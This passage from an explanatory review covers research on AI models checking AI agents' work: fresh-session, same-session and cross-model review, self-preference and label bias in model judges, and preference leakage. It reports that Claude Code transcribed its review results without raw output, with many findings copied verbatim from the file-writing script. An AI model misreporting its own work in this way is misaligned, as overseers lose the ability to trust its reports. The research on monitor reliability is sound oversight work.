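| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and work | 24.0% | 35.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude, as a subagent | Request and work | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Claude, second pass in the same session | Whole conversation and first review | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

The best outside reviewer scored 3.7 points higher than Claude in a fresh session, but the difference was not statistically significant, and 30 pieces of work are too few to rule out a real one. The F1 score also weights precision and recall equally. If missed errors are much more harmful than false alarms, GPT-5.4's higher recall matters more than its slightly lower precision.

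Only the second pass differed significantly from fresh-session review. Its score may be low partly because Claude was told to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before, which gave it reason not to repeat correct findings. Even so, a GPT-5.4 review was a better use of the extra call. In the first run, a same-session review and a second pass together matched 53 of the 150 errors, while a same-session review and a GPT-5.4 review matched 77.

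A fresh session was only 1.5 points better than the same session. This difference is also not significant, and it seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' results. This may be because Claude had planted the errors deliberately in other sessions rather than making them while doing the work. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias is weaker for actions the model did not take itself.

Testing with planted errors may also understate the benefit of a different model. Claude presumably knew that the errors it planted were errors. It is unlikely to have planted false claims that it believes, so the test contains few of the errors that a different model would be best placed to catch, and it mostly measures how thoroughly each reviewer searches.

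### One review of each kind

The two kinds of review found partly different errors. In the first run, Claude in a fresh session matched 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4, given only the work, matched 64. They had 35 in common, so together they matched 85 (56.7%). Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together matched significantly fewer, 64 (42.7%).

The gain might, however, come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger model rather than a different one. To test this, Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces for which no session had failed. The mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76, a difference that could be due to chance.

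Claude and GPT-5.4 also matched more of the same errors than they would have if their findings had been independent. In that case, they would have had about 24 errors in common and matched about 96 together, rather than 85. GPT-5.4 matched 43% of all the errors but only 31% of those Claude had missed (29 of 94). Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total from 85 to 87.

By a rough keyword count, about 9% of the outside models' false alarms came from gaps in their own knowledge. Most of these were claims that a feature or tool, typically one connected with Claude, did not exist. A checker with no knowledge of a new feature may reject sound work that uses it.

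The kind of work seemed to matter too. On tutorials, all six outside conditions scored higher than all four Claude conditions. On code, Claude in a fresh session had the highest F1, at 40.7%. Song did not test these differences for significance.

In a further small study by Song, three models audited two software libraries as an attacker, a defender and an architect. Two audits shared 23% of their combined findings when the same model played different roles, and 15% when different models played the same role. Changing the role therefore changed the findings, but changing the model changed them more. Nobody checked whether the reported flaws were real, so some of the variety may come from false alarms.

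### How far to trust the experiment

Song's study is a single-author preprint, and its weakest part is the record of Claude's reviews. Claude Code ran those 360 sessions and transcribed the results into files without keeping the raw output. In one same-session run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song excluded that run and treats the other Claude records as unverified, but the comparison between 56.7% and 42.7% depends on them.

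The scoring is also uncertain. A program decided whether a finding matched a planted error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. A finding that cited the right line could earn credit even if it described the wrong problem. The program also compared the words in each finding with Korean descriptions of the errors, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. A real defect that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm.

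Luck also affected the published comparison. Claude's three fresh-session runs matched 56, 37 and 29 errors. Across the runs, mixed pairs matched 44.7% to 56.7% of errors and pairs of Claude reviews matched 30.0% to 42.7%, so the published comparison uses the top of both ranges. Song then repeated the comparison on another benchmark's public data, where the mixed pair's advantage was 0.5 points and could easily have been zero. That data came from early 2024 and recorded only whether each response contained an error.

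### Same family or another family

Lu and colleagues studied the same question with many more models, and on errors the models had made naturally. They had 37 open models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, solve problems from nine benchmarks. Their main comparison used 21 of these models as checkers, drawn from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Each checker reasoned about a problem and an answer, then marked the answer correct or incorrect. The answer came from the checker itself, from another model in its family, or from a model in a different family.

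Checkers improved results least when judging their own answers, somewhat more when judging answers from other models in their family, and most when judging answers from other families. Self-checking added almost nothing for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families. As models became better at solving problems, they became more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Training in reasoning strengthened this pattern. It raised Qwen3's accuracy as a solver by 35.4% but reduced what Qwen3 gained from checking itself.

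The cause may be earlier self-checking rather than favouritism. Qwen3 used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its solutions and DeepSeek in 73%, compared with 1–2% for the other two families. If a model has already checked its answer while working, the remaining errors are those it missed, and a second check by the same model will probably miss many of them too.

Part of the advantage of checking across model families may come from differences in the solvers' strength. When a strong model checks other models instead of itself, most of them are weaker solvers, which leave more room for improvement. A checker can raise the share of correct answers by at most 10 percentage points if the solver is right 90% of the time, but by up to 60 if it is right 40% of the time. Weaker solvers' errors are probably also easier to spot.

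Family names are also an imperfect guide to how different two models are. The "DeepSeek" models in the study were Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained further on the output of its own reasoning model. Lu and colleagues therefore also compared the text of the models' solutions. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, even when the checker and solver came from different families.

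Jain tested the effect of a checker's strength directly in *The Self-Verification Cliff*. A model produced eight solutions to each of 86 competition problems, and a checker chose one. When GPT-5.4-mini checked its own solutions, it chose a correct one on 41.9% of the problems, although at least one of the eight was correct on 54.7%. A stronger checker from another family scored 3.5 points higher than GPT-5.4-mini did on its own solutions, and a weaker one scored 2.3 points lower. These differences amount to only three and two problems, so they only hint that a different model has to be a capable one.

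### Whether judges favour their own work

A model might also accept its own work because it prefers it. A much-cited source for this idea is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and that models better at recognising their own text favoured it more.

A strong model's answers may be better than the alternatives, in which case a fair judge would prefer them too. A model's preference for its own work is therefore not in itself evidence of bias. Researchers have tried several ways to separate quality from bias.

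One test uses questions with known answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports in its review of earlier work that, in such tests, much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. Another study in that review attributed about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about hard questions.

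A second way is to compare a model's scores for its own work with other judges' scores for the same work. Chae and colleagues had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, 30 times. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Because the models wrote no text, they couldn't favour their own writing style. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest difference, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the harshness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores, the models' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points.

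Labels did bias the scores. On a seven-point scale, the same selection scored about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed it to "another language model", whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed this bias. Khullar and colleagues concluded that stating who wrote a patch has little effect, but the two studies may disagree mostly about what counts as a small effect. The differences Khullar and colleagues found were typically under 0.5 on a ten-point scale, which is close to the 0.4 found here. A gate can avoid this bias by not telling the checker whose work it is reading.

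Hiding an output's author from the checker doesn't help if the working agent has learned the checker's preferences. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They trained smaller "student" models on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against one another.

The researchers' leakage score measures favouritism by how much more often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge. Suppose student A wins 60% of its contests against student B when A's teacher judges, and 40% when B's teacher does. The average is 50%, and 60% is one fifth higher, so the score is 20%. If A were simply better, it would win equally often with either judge and the score would be zero.

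For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the average leakage score was 23.6% with one student model and 27.9% with another. The Llama and Gemini pair also showed clear leakage, at 16.4% and 21.9%, while the scores for GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero. A low score shows only that the two teachers judged alike, and they may have had the same bias. Leakage was greater when a larger share of the training data came from the teacher.

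The judges in this experiment were choosing between chatbot answers, so the scores do not measure how often a checker would miss defects. But they show that a checker from another company can still be biased toward the working agent if that agent was trained on the checker's output.

### A strong relative or a weaker stranger

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's working agent makes 1,000 code changes, of which 100 are wrong, and the company can pay for one checker. The stronger candidate comes from the agent's own model family. It catches 80% of the errors whose cause it doesn't share with the agent, and none of the others. The weaker candidate comes from another developer. It shares the cause of 10% of the agent's errors and misses all of those, but catches 60% of the rest.

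By Anchan and Sen's formula, *q*(1 − *ρ*), the weaker checker catches 54 of the 100 errors. The strong checker's result depends on how many causes of error it shares with the agent:

| Share of errors whose cause the strong checker shares | Caught by the strong checker | Caught by the weaker checker |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 54 |
| 32.5% | 54 | 54 |
| 40% | 48 | 54 |

The weaker checker may not be the better choice even if it catches more errors. If the strong checker rejects 3% of the 900 sound changes (27) and the weaker one rejects 8% (72), then in the bottom row the weaker checker catches six more errors but rejects 45 more sound changes. It is worth using only if a missed error does more than 7.5 times as much harm as a false rejection.

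If the company already has the strong checker and can afford a second review, the weaker checker can be the better second reviewer even though it is the worse first one. In the top row, the strong checker misses 36 errors, including 20 it can never catch and 16 it missed by chance. Running it again in a fresh session would catch about 13 of the 16. The weaker checker would catch about 19 of the 36 if its misses were unrelated to the strong checker's. But some errors are hard for both, as they were for Claude and GPT-5.4 in Song's experiment. If the weaker checker catches fewer than 13 of the 36, a second run of the strong one is better.

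The company can choose between the checkers without knowing the cause of each error. It can run both on errors that its agent made in real work and that were discovered later. If it instead used planted errors that didn't reflect the agent's blind spots, the strong checker would look better in every row of the table, by about 80% to 60%.
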